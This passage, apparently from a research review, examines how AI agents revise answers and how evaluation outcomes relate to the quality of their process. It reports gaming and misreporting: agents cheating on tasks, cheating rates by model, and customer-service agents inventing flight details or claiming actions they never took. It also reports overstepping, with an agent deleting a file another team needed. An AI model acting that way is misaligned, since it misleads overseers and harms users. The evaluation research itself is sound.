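| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4 of 100 | 3 of 73 | 0.6 points |

All eleven models had more correct answers after revising than before, though for seven of them the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Across all the models, revision corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong answers (7%) and made 33 of 744 correct answers (4%) wrong.

Whether revising helps depends partly on how accurate the first answers were. Revising made MiniMax M3 more accurate even though its spoiling rate was nearly three times its repair rate, because about 90% of its first answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, its accuracy would have fallen by 3.6 points at the same two rates.

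These gains probably overstate the benefit of revision a little. Some first answers were only tentative leads, so part of the improvement comes from the model finishing its reasoning. The comparison also leaves out attempts that lacked a clear first answer or a final answer. This matters most for Doubao, whose final accuracy was 86.4% on the 132 puzzles in the comparison and 41.2% on all 400.

### Why reflection and backtracking can be signs of trouble

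In ordinary logs, signs of reconsideration often accompany failure. Gao and colleagues labelled the behaviour in 32 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, half of which had resolved their software issue. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in unresolved runs and 2.8% in resolved ones (a difference of 6.7 percentage points, 95% interval 1.2 to 12.2).

Agents may reflect because something has gone wrong, which would explain this result. An agent with a working fix has little to reconsider at the end of its run. The runs also covered different tasks, so difficult bugs may have caused both the reflection and the failure. The label also applies when the agent changes nothing. Gao and colleagues found that papers on agents mostly use "reflection" to mean thinking about past behaviour, and less often to mean fixing it.

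Backtracking in written reasoning has a similar but less consistent link with errors. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked solutions to math problems. They tested nine versions of the model, from before training to the end of training, and counted phrases such as "wait", "hold on" and "mistake" in the answers.

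On graduate-level science questions, wrong answers contained more backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens than right ones in all nine versions. The gap was largest an eighth of the way through training, when wrong answers had 26.8 and right answers had 12.3. By the end of training, the rates were 9.9 and 9.2. On programming problems, the rate was higher for wrong answers in four versions and for right answers in another four, while the untrained model produced no backtracking phrases. Phrases about checking, such as "verify", were more common in right answers in eight of the nine versions on both sets of questions.

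Ren and colleagues did not compare answers to the same question, so question difficulty may again explain part of the pattern. Counting phrases is also a poor way to measure revision. A much smaller model in the same study wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times, without making progress, until it reached its output limit. Guo and colleagues tested how well such phrases identify effective revisions, using 110 reasoning logs in which human reviewers had confirmed 62. The phrases flagged 85 events, but only 48 of them were confirmed revisions.

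Failed attempts to recover can also make a run longer. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, introduced faults into websites agents had to use. When a fault required the agent to back out of a blocked path and try another, failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of six agents. The average difference was 2.4 steps. An auditor who gave credit for every attempt to change course could therefore score some of these failures higher than the successes.

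### Removing the reasoning behind an answer

Guo and colleagues tested whether two Qwen models would revise their answers better without their earlier reasoning. They stopped each model just after it had identified a conflict between the puzzle and its leading answer. The model then continued either with its earlier reasoning in context or with only the puzzle, the task and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

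| | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed with a wrong answer | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Repaired a wrong answer | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Spoiled a right answer | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the reasoning made both models much more likely to drop a wrong answer. This supports the view that earlier steps anchor a model, which Ríos-García and colleagues also drew from their tests with inserted reasoning. But the models usually replaced the wrong answer with another wrong one or gave none. In total, they corrected seven more wrong answers and spoiled eight more correct ones than they did with the reasoning left in.

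The increase in repairs was not statistically significant for either model, and few right answers were at risk. Removing the reasoning also shortened the prompt, which could itself have affected the results. Even so, an auditor who measured only how readily the models abandoned a wrong answer would have recorded a large improvement, although the number of right answers hardly changed.

### Replaying a model's own mistake

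Pagadala and colleagues controlled the evidence more tightly. They asked four open-weight models all 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus without any documents, and kept the questions each model got wrong. They then put the model's own wrong answer in the conversation and asked the question again with different sets of passages. The models had no search tool in this part of the study, which covered 709 questions and 26,665 combinations of model, question, passages and wording.

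The wrong answer appeared as a tentative guess by the assistant, a confident statement by the assistant, or a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The text of each question and its passages was the same in all three cases, so any difference in results must come from the conversation or from chance.

Without any passages, models that gave a definite answer repeated a confident mistake 95% of the time. With passages that lacked the answer, they repeated it 82% of the time if the passages were merely on topic, and 53% if they came from documents that the benchmark marks as relevant. This weaker evidence made models less likely to repeat the mistake, but it rarely led them to the right answer.

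When the passages contained the answer, three of the four models were nearly unaffected by their own earlier confidence. The table compares each model's responses to the same passages with and without a wrong answer in the conversation.

| Model | Questions | Confident assistant: right answers lost and gained | Net change | Insistent user: right answers lost and gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
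| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 10 and 10 | 0.0 points | 19 and 9 | −3.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 542 | 7 and 1 | −1.1 points | 14 and 1 | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 17 and 7 | −2.0 points | 67 and 5 | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 523 | 102 and 18 | −16.1 points | 179 and 7 | −32.9 points |

Nemotron was the exception. Even when shown the right answer, it repeated its earlier mistake in 27.5% of cases after a confident statement and in 49.1% when the user insisted. With tentative wording, the rate was 7.5%. At least for this model, stating a first answer less firmly seems to make it easier to correct.

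The insistent user affected gpt-oss differently. Among the questions it had answered correctly from the passages alone, it declined to answer 34 and adopted the user's mistake on 19. Counting only right answers would treat both outcomes the same, although a user would probably prefer to hear that the model could not confirm the claim. The insistent wording changed both the speaker and the request, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether social pressure or the request for confirmation caused the effect.

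An earlier answer can also make a model less likely to decline a question when it doesn't have the answer. Gemma declined 383 questions when its passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, and the conversation included no earlier mistake. When the conversation did include a confident mistake, Gemma repeated it on 160 of those questions.

In this experiment, each model answered only once per condition, so some of the individual gains and losses are random. Every first answer was wrong, so this part measures how often models repair wrong answers but not how often they spoil correct ones. The four models are also much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026.

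### What happens when the agent has to find the correction itself?

Qwen3.5 and Nemotron also worked as search agents on 100 of the questions, with up to 20 rounds of searching and opening pages. The conversation began with no guess, a wrong guess or a right guess, and each guess came with the words "but I'm not sure".

| First guess | Qwen3.5: right at the end | Nemotron: right at the end |
|---|---|---|
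| None | 29% | 13% |
| Wrong | 26% | 19% |
| Right | 46% | 34% |

The last row shows that agents that started with the right answer ended without it on 54% and 66% of questions. If we treat these as spoiling rates and the figures for a wrong guess as repair rates, the break-even points are about 33% for Qwen3.5 and 22% for Nemotron. An agent whose first guesses were right more often than that would do better to submit them without searching.

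That calculation overstates the danger of searching. The researchers gave the model the right guess even on questions it could not have answered by itself, so it had little reason to trust the guess. Runs that ended without a readable answer also counted as wrong, and Nemotron had many of them. The figures still show that an evaluation that tests agents only on their errors can miss a large part of the effect.

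A wrong guess made both agents more likely to give that wrong answer, by 8 points for Qwen3.5 and 18 for Nemotron, but it did not detectably change which pages either agent found first. Qwen3.5 submitted the wrong guess on ten questions. Its searches had returned a page containing the right answer on eight of them, but it had opened such a page on only three. Nemotron submitted the wrong guess on 21 questions, and its searches returned no page containing the right answer on any of them. Better searching might help Nemotron, while Qwen3.5 more often needed to read what it had already found.

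Returning more results per search had little effect on accuracy by itself. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, agents with a wrong guess found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answer, but accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. This tests longer result lists, which are only loosely related to varied queries, but it fits Li and Zhao's finding that search agents often fail to open the right paper.

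Pagadala and colleagues then intervened at later stages on a smaller set of 25 or 26 questions. They put either a page containing the answer at the top of the first results or the decisive passage in the agent's instructions.

| Change from unaided search | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Nemotron accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right page at the top of the results | +22.0 points (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 points (−4.1 to 25.0) |
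| Decisive passage supplied | +57.1 points (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 points (10.0 to 42.0) |

Even with the right page at the top, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Supplying the passage raised Qwen3.5 to 44 right answers in 50 runs. Nemotron gained less because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer, although it had the passage from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

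### Reports that lose material as agents revise them

Revising a report can improve one part and make another worse, whereas a short answer is either right or wrong. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five deep research systems, including OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, write reports and then revise them. Experts wrote lists of the points each report should cover, and a judge model graded the coverage of each point as absent, partial or complete.

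The feedback was either a general request to reflect on the report and revise it, a note identifying a missing point, or a request to change the format. The ranges below cover the five systems, and the ranges for coverage also cover the three sets of questions.

| Feedback | Systems made the requested change | Points already covered that became weaker or disappeared | Change in overall coverage |
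|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect and revise | Not applicable | 9% to 21% | −7.3 to +3.8 points |
| Add one missing point | 90% to 94% | 24% to 39% | −11.5 to +2.5 points |
| Change the format | 86% to 99% | 14% to 28% | −16.2 to −1.0 points |

The systems nearly always made the change the user asked for, but the reports usually covered less afterwards because the revisions damaged more points than they added. Suppose a draft covers 12 of 20 required points and the user asks for one more. A system that makes the change 92% of the time gains about 0.9 of a point on average. In the study, systems given this kind of feedback also weakened or dropped an average of 31% of what they had already covered, which in this example is nearly four points.

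Some of the apparent damage may be noise from the judge, which could grade an unchanged passage as complete one time and partial the next. Noise can't easily explain why the rate of apparent damage was more than twice as high after a request for a missing point as after a general request to reflect. Chen and colleagues suggest that specific requests lead to more aggressive editing.

Sonar's citations also got worse after the general request to reflect. Its reports contained no citations 68% of the time, and the share of its cited claims that the sources supported fell by 56 to 67 percentage points. Its presentation scores rose in the same condition, so a reader who checked only for polish might have preferred the revised report.

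Even by the fourth version, the systems were still damaging about 20% to 30% of the earlier content in each round. They also undid their own corrections. Sonar had satisfied 90% of the users' requests after the first revision, but after the third, only 66% of all the requests so far were still satisfied. Several systems did improve gradually, so repeated feedback can help, but less than you would expect from the number of successful edits.

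Systems did less damage when one message listed several missing points. Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies, on OpenAI's system and on an open one called DR Tulu. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan roughly halved the damage after requests for a missing point. Handing the revision to a separate model trained to follow instructions reduced the damage to about 10%, and coverage rose by 5.1 and 5.8 points over the first draft. However, the share of supported citations in the OpenAI reports fell by 30 points with the separate model and by 22 without it.

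The systems and their underlying models are no longer current, and newer ones may edit more carefully. The method still applies to them because it measures what a revision damages as well as what it fixes.

### Small steps in forecasting

A forecast can change by degrees, so we can ask whether a revision was the right size. Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that human forecasters who update often and in small steps are more accurate. This finding comes from comparing different people, so it does not show that a given forecaster would improve by updating more often. Someone who starts with a good estimate is also less likely to need large corrections.

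Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a harness that makes the size of each adjustment visible. Their system, AuditForecast, first calculates a base probability from a quantitative model, such as one for share prices. The agent then looks for relevant facts that the model leaves out and gives each a multiplier. The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

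final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Suppose the base probability is 40%, so the odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. One fact favours the event, with a multiplier of 1.5, and another counts against it, with a multiplier of 0.8. The final odds are 0.8, or a probability of about 44%.

These adjustments happen within a single forecast, unlike the repeated updates of the human forecasters. The adjustments improved accuracy for all three models that Cao and colleagues tested, on all three sources of questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would cross a threshold, the adjustments lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.0980 to 0.0938. Most of GPT-5.4's advantage over two specialised time-series models, which scored about 0.124, came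 from the base probability.

Once the outcomes were known, Cao and colleagues also had a judge model rate the individual adjustments on questions about share prices. It rated 73% as being in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. When the size was wrong, GPT-5.4 had overstated a fact much more often than it had understated one. Knowing the outcome may have influenced these ratings, since a sensible adjustment can look mistaken after an unlikely event. If the ratings are sound, the agent's errors tend to be adjustments that are too large, a tendency that research on people suggests avoiding.

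The harness also requires the agent to check that each fact is new to the base model and independent of the other facts. Otherwise the agent could count the same news twice and move its forecast too far. Removing either check made the forecasts less accurate in a follow-up test, but the test covered only 37 events, so it is weak evidence.

### Which revisions help?

The most useful revisions respond to information that the agent did not have when it first answered. Even on the rebus puzzles, outside information helped more than further thought. Guo and colleagues gave three models a description of each picture, and accuracy rose by 10 to 16 percentage points. Adding a hint about how to solve the puzzle changed accuracy by −2 to +5 points. The models had the description from the beginning, so the gain reflects the value of the information more than skill at revising.

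An agent can revise a conclusion in response to contrary evidence only if it sees that evidence, and sometimes it has to look for it. In tests by Yin and colleagues, some faulty websites confirmed actions that they had not carried out. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on an imitation of Amazon, received a false confirmation, and finished at the fifth step without looking at the order. Six agents together failed in 70% of 504 runs with this kind of fault. Across all the faults, three-quarters of the failures that the researchers could classify ended with the agent declaring the task finished when a required change was missing. Rereading the page would often have given the agent a reason to revise its conclusion.

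The timing of revisions has received less study, though a revision can only help if the agent can still act on it. Gao and colleagues describe two coding runs. In the successful run, the agent reflected on its work at turns 6 and 7 of 10, while testing its patch. In the failed run, the agent reflected at turn 15 of 16 and then submitted, noting that it could not run a server to test the change. In their larger sample, the agent recognised a limit of this kind and submitted anyway in four of 16 unresolved runs and one of 16 resolved runs. Those numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

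A model also has to keep a good revision until its final answer. Guo and colleagues rated each interpretation of a puzzle on whether its answer was right, how much of the evidence it used, and how well the two fitted together. Depending on the model, 8% to 60% of the better interpretations were dropped before the final answer. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of 1,084. Not all the dropped interpretations contained the right answer, because the rating also gives credit for better use of the evidence.

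The forecasting agents had a similar problem with news. A ceasefire involving Iran was a main cause of a stock market rally in April 2026. The agents' search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but only about half of the forecasts for 22 April included it as a factor.

Producing more alternatives helps only if the agent can recognise the best one. Qwen 3.7 Plus made three fresh attempts at each of 60 puzzles it had got wrong. At least one attempt was right on 16 puzzles when it worked without its earlier reasoning, and on 8 when it worked with it. When the model then chose among its attempts, it picked the right answer on 10 of the 16 puzzles and 7 of the 8. Working without the earlier reasoning therefore produced a right answer on twice as many puzzles, but only three more correct final answers.

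## Why do some poor processes succeed and some good ones fail?

Poor processes often succeed because the outcome measure does not cover their flaws. Good processes can fail because the agent draws the wrong conclusion from sound evidence, or because the grader is wrong. Some mismatches are only apparent, because a process score can be low when the agent's route is unusual but sound.

### Lucky passes in software repair

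*AgentLens* gives the most detailed account of poor processes that still pass. It covers 1,815 runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, by eight models in one harness. None of the models is newer than GPT-5.3-Codex or Claude Opus 4.6, so all are well behind the best of December 2026. 1,136 of the runs passed, and *AgentLens* classes 122 of those (10.7%) as lucky.

The software reaches that verdict in three steps:

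1. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploration at first but as verification once the agent has edited that file.
2. It merges five other passing runs on the same task into a branching map. Equivalent actions share a path, and the map branches where the runs went different ways.
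3. It compares the run with the map and gives it a score from 0 to 100.

A quarter of the score is coverage, the share of the best-matching path that the run also followed. Another 40% depends on whether the run went through similar stages and actions in a similar order, and 10% simply records whether it passed. The remaining quarter is coherence:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves).

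Going from reading code to editing it is a forward move, and going from testing back to reading is a backward move. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves that stay within a stage and four blind retries scores 6/8 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.5. An agent therefore loses points when a failed test makes it look at the code again, even though doing so is sometimes the right response and can save the run.

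Passing runs that score 70 or more are "ideal" (229 runs), those from 47 up to 70 are "solid" (785), and those below 47 are "lucky". The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, in which a similar threshold best separated passes from failures on a differently weighted score. It is a reasonable choice, but the 10.7% would change with a different cutoff.

*AgentLens* sorts the lucky passes into five mechanisms.

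| Mechanism | Runs | Average steps | Runs with any verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 35.6 | 25 |
| Partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 12.1 | 23 |
| Quick fix, never checked | 19 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Valid but different approach | 15 | 15.5 | 13 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 4 |

How a poor process succeeds depends strongly on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 quick, unchecked fixes, which *AgentLens* attributes to overconfidence. Memorization is another possible explanation, since OpenAI found signs that leading models had trained on some of the benchmark's solutions. Lucky passes made up 18.7% of Opus 4.6's successes but only 0.5% of Opus 4.5's.

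Not all of these runs were lucky in the ordinary sense. All five cases of unfocused exploration came from GPT-4.1. In one of them, the agent made a one-line fix to Django and had passing tests by step 43, then wasted 57 more steps rereading the same directories. A run by GPT-5.2-Codex was classed as repeated attempts, though many engineers would consider its process normal. The agent searched the wrong directory, found the right one, reproduced the bug, made one correct edit and tested it.

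Lucky passes were less chaotic than ideal ones on at least one measure. Repetitive cycles of actions appeared in 15.6% of lucky passes and 41.5% of ideal ones, probably because ideal runs tended to be longer. The clearest difference was in how many steps blind retries wasted when they occurred, which averaged 11.4 in lucky passes and 2.7 in ideal ones.

### Corrupt success in customer service

In customer service, a breach of procedure may not show in the outcome. An agent that cancels the right booking after misquoting the refund rules leaves the database in the same state as one that quoted them correctly. Cao and colleagues call a task completed with such a violation a "corrupt success".

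GPT-5 read each transcript together with the company's policy and the expected solution. A success counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Agent and domain | Reported success | Clean success | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
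| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral has a higher reported success rate than Kimi but a lower clean success rate, so the violations are frequent enough to change which agent a company would choose. The faults also differ by model. Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds, while GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry out an action the customer had agreed to, then never did.

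Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge had flagged in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Few of the judge's flags there were wrong, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the agents, so any leniency towards its own work would make its results look better than they were. The six conditions also treat all violations alike, although an invented price is usually worse than an unanswered question.

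In a few cases, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never had the chance to perform it, but the benchmark still recorded a success.

Similarly, some agents gave correct answers without running the prescribed tools. The grader judged those answers correctly but did not check whether the agents had followed the procedure.

### Cheating on the task

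Agents sometimes pass a test in a way its designers would not accept, which is known as reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

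| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

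Because cheating rates vary this widely, two current models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how many of their passes they achieved without cheating. But the tracker counts every run in which an agent cheated, whether or not cheating produced a pass, so its rate doesn't measure how much cheating inflates pass rates.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured that inflation directly on 23 cybersecurity tasks with 22 models. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% if passes that involved cheating are excluded. Cheating was therefore involved in 37.1% of the passes.

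Estimates like these also depend on who checks for cheating and how. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. NIST cautions that its transcript review can miss cases, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its own monitor as lower bounds. Different models and conditions may account for part of the gap between estimates.

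### Results decided at the last step

A sound investigation can still end in the wrong answer. In the invented bridge run, the agent had seen both 1931 and 1934 before it answered, so a less careful final step could have produced the wrong date from the same searches.

*Divergent Paths* measured how often this happens by repeating only the diagnosis in finished medical runs. In each run, the agent had questioned a simulated patient and could order tests before it gave a diagnosis. For each model, the researchers took ten runs on each of 20 cases and repeated the final turn of each run ten times, with the same randomness as before. If the evidence settles the diagnosis, all ten new answers should be right or all ten wrong.

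| Model | All ten answers right or all wrong | Right in more than two but fewer than eight | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% of runs | 34% of runs | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.99 |

The last column shows the highest AUC that any prediction from the steps before the diagnosis could reach. It is the AUC of a predictor that scores each run by its exact chance of ending in a right answer, without access to the answer the model then gives.

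An invented example shows why such a predictor still makes mistakes. Suppose ten runs each have a 90% chance of success and ten have a 30% chance. On average, the first group produces nine successes and one failure, and the second produces three successes and seven failures. Matching each of the 12 successes with each of the 8 failures gives 96 pairs. The predictor ranks 63 pairs correctly, ties on 30 and gets 3 wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 78/96, or about 0.81.

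The real ceilings may be slightly lower than those in the table. Ten new answers give only a rough estimate of a run's chance of success, and sampling error makes the runs look more different from one another than they are.

But randomness at the last step does not explain most of the difficulty of predicting these outcomes. The main predictor in *Divergent Paths* compares a run with labelled successes and failures on the same case. Its AUC was 0.78 to 0.87 for the three weaker models, about 0.08 to 0.14 below their ceilings. These gaps are approximate because the two experiments used different sets of cases.

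The steps also predict so little because of what the model already knows. When the researchers stopped the agents from ordering tests, 62% to 83% of the cases, depending on the model, showed no confirmed drop in success. In many of those cases the agent could probably reach the diagnosis without the tests, so how carefully it chose them would make little difference to the outcome.

Neither result applies to every kind of agent. The researchers point out that the ceiling has no counterpart in their customer-service and tool-calling benchmarks, where the result depends on the state of the environment. If an agent has already changed the wrong booking, rewording its last message won't help. The result for GPT-5.6-Terra also suggests that randomness at the last step matters less for stronger models, though the evidence comes from a single strong model. This randomness is only one source of variation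 between repeated runs, since an agent can also search or act differently from the start.

Good steps can also end in a repeatable failure. On most of the twelve simple bugs that no agent fixed, the agent misjudged where the fix belonged or how broad it should be, so resampling its last step would probably not have helped.

### When the grader is wrong

Sometimes the work and the answer are both good, but the grader rejects them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks, and 41.5% for medical tasks.

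Task faults fall into three groups. The instructions may leave out something the grader requires, as when a task says "sort the records" without giving an order but the test accepts only one. The environment may lack a program that the instructions tell the agent to use. The grader may be too narrow, too broad or wrong. For example, a test might reject a correct program because its output doesn't end with a blank line.

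The 25.7% figure is uncertain. The maintainers of one coding benchmark had independently identified 21 faults, and the automated auditor clearly found 14 of them and partly found three more. But on two science benchmarks with existing lists of faults, only 41% and 50% of its findings clearly matched a listed fault. Some of the rest may be real faults missing from the lists, and some are probably false alarms.

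Removing the tasks with reported faults raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of models. Scores may have risen because faulty graders mostly reject good work, or simply because the flagged tasks were harder.

A grader that is too broad can create lucky passes. One task, on the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes in *AgentLens*. The paper describes three of these, and in two the agent appears never to have changed the library's source code. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug and stopped, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching files. *AgentLens* classes the first run as a partial fix and the second as repeated attempts. Either the hidden tests accepted the unfixed code or the record missed an edit. In both cases the measurement is at fault, so neither run shows that a poor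 process can fix a bug.

The same kind of error affects process scores. In a run on the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex found the relevant file, reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored only 37 and counted as lucky because its approach to the fix was not in the reference map. An auditor who read the log would probably have judged the process good.

### Is a lucky pass only an unfamiliar route?

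The Sphinx run suggests an objection to the whole "lucky" category. If the score compares each run with a few earlier successes, a run might be called "lucky" only because it differs from them. *AgentLens* reports several checks relevant to this objection.

- **Unusual runs in general.** About 53% of passing runs overlapped little with the reference map but moved through the task in an orderly way. *AgentLens* rates these as solid, so an unusual route alone does not usually make a pass lucky.
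- **The "valid but different" group.** Removing its 15 runs lowers the lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.
- **References from other models.** Models might score well because their own runs are in the map. Excluding those runs lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, typically by about two points, and left their ranking mostly unchanged.
- **Lucky passes in the references.** Removing them from the maps raised the lucky rate from 8.3% to 9.2%, so poor reference runs were hiding some lucky passes.
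- **Rules for matching actions.** Making it moderately easier or harder for two actions to count as equivalent did not change the lucky rate.

These checks rule out the strong form of the objection, but the 9.4% probably still includes some unfamiliar routes. The "valid but different" group contains the runs left over after the software assigned the other four mechanisms, and no human sorted the runs. The partial fixes overlapped with the reference solutions by only 16.7% on average, but a complete fix of a different design could also have low overlap. *AgentLens* infers that the tests failed to cover the missing parts. Confirming that would require reading the 41 patches or running stricter tests on them.

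If all 41 of those runs were valid alternatives, the lucky rate would fall to 5.8% (66 of 1,136). A plausible range is therefore about 6% to 9%, assuming the cutoff is right. The rate also depends on which passing runs are used as references. The 8.3% baseline comes from rebuilding the maps with a different selection of passing runs, and that change alone removed more than a fifth of the lucky passes.

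None of the checks shows that lucky passes are fragile. *AgentLens* has several runs by each model on most tasks, but it does not report whether a model that passes a task luckily fails it more often on other attempts.

### Which mismatches are random and which are systematic?

A random mismatch weakens the link between process and outcome, while a systematic one can weaken it, strengthen it or change which agent looks better. Suppose 50 of 100 runs are good work and 50 are bad, and a process score separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.90. The test passes all the good runs but also wrongly passes ten bad ones. The AUC for predicting a pass then depends on which ten they are:

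| The ten bad runs that pass | AUC for predicting a pass |
|---|---|
| A random selection of the bad runs | 0.83 |
| The ten with the lowest process scores | 0.73 |
| Ten whose process scores look like those of good runs | 1.00 |

In the last case, the test and the process score are wrong about the same runs. The other 40 bad runs score below every good run, so the score predicts passes perfectly even though a sixth of the passing runs are bad. A high correlation can therefore mean that both measures fail to detect an agent's cheating.

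Randomness in the final answer is the clearest source of noise. It affects good and bad runs without favouring any agent, and averaging over many runs removes most of it.

Corrupt success and cheating systematically inflate reported success, for some models far more than for others. More runs would only measure the inflated figure more precisely. These violations usually weaken the link between process and result if the process score detects them, but make it look stronger than it is if the score misses them.

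Benchmark faults can make a good process fail or a poor one succeed. If a test rejects every valid solution, all agents fail, so researchers can't compare agents on that task, and including it in pooled results adds noise. If a test accepts only one of several valid designs, it favours agents that happen to choose that design, and repeating the runs will not correct the bias.

Process scores built from successful runs are biased against unusual approaches. The *AgentLens* maps contain only passing runs, so a failed run that took a sensible but different approach loses points. This tends to strengthen the link between the score and the outcome, while penalising valid but unusual passes weakens it. *AgentLens* also adds 10 points for passing, which would strengthen the link further, so it leaves these points out when testing how well the score separates passes from failures.

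## What does a process score add once the outcome and the cost are known?

In the most direct test so far, adding a large enough judge's score to the visible outcome and the cost slightly improved predictions of the hidden quality of an agent's work. Smaller judges gave no clear improvement. The judge helped most on runs where the visible outcome left the real quality uncertain. The judge could also read the finished work, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from assessing the process.

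### The same question in psychology and medicine

Psychologists call a test's contribution beyond existing information its incremental validity. For a university that already has applicants' school grades, an entrance exam has incremental validity only if it improves predictions of their later results. Lee Sechrest proposed the idea in 1963. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) found that most areas of applied psychology had still done too little to test for incremental validity.

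When two measures overlap, the analysis credits the shared information to whichever is entered first. Auditors usually have the outcome and the cost without extra work, so it makes sense to enter those first and the process score last.

A new measure can improve a prediction without capturing anything new. The average of two inaccurate thermometers is usually closer to the true temperature than either reading alone, though both measure the same thing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed that measurement error often leads researchers to wrongly claim incremental validity, and that large samples can make the problem worse. A judge's score could likewise improve a prediction simply because it is a second rough measure of how much work the agent did.

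Medical researchers ask a stricter version of this question about surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for them in 1989. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, the criteria rest on the ideas that the surrogate should be associated with the true endpoint and should capture the treatment's effect on it. Tumour shrinkage fails the second requirement if a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. The full standard is probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

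The second requirement matters when a team uses process scores to choose between harnesses. Most of Agent-Rigor's lead in process score, for example, came from the planning document it makes agents write. If the plans don't account for its better code, the score is a poor surrogate for comparing harnesses, even if it predicts success well among runs within a single harness.

### A test with a hidden endpoint

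Yan and colleagues measured how much adding a process score to the visible result and the cost raises the AUC for predicting a hidden consequence. The agents' task comes from *SWT-Bench* (2024), in which an agent reads a bug report and writes a test that should fail before the real fix and pass after it. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, wrote tests for 158 bugs in seven Python repositories. They could read the code and run draft tests on the buggy version but never saw the fix. Each run allowed up to 14 actions, and the study collected 1,255 trajectories.

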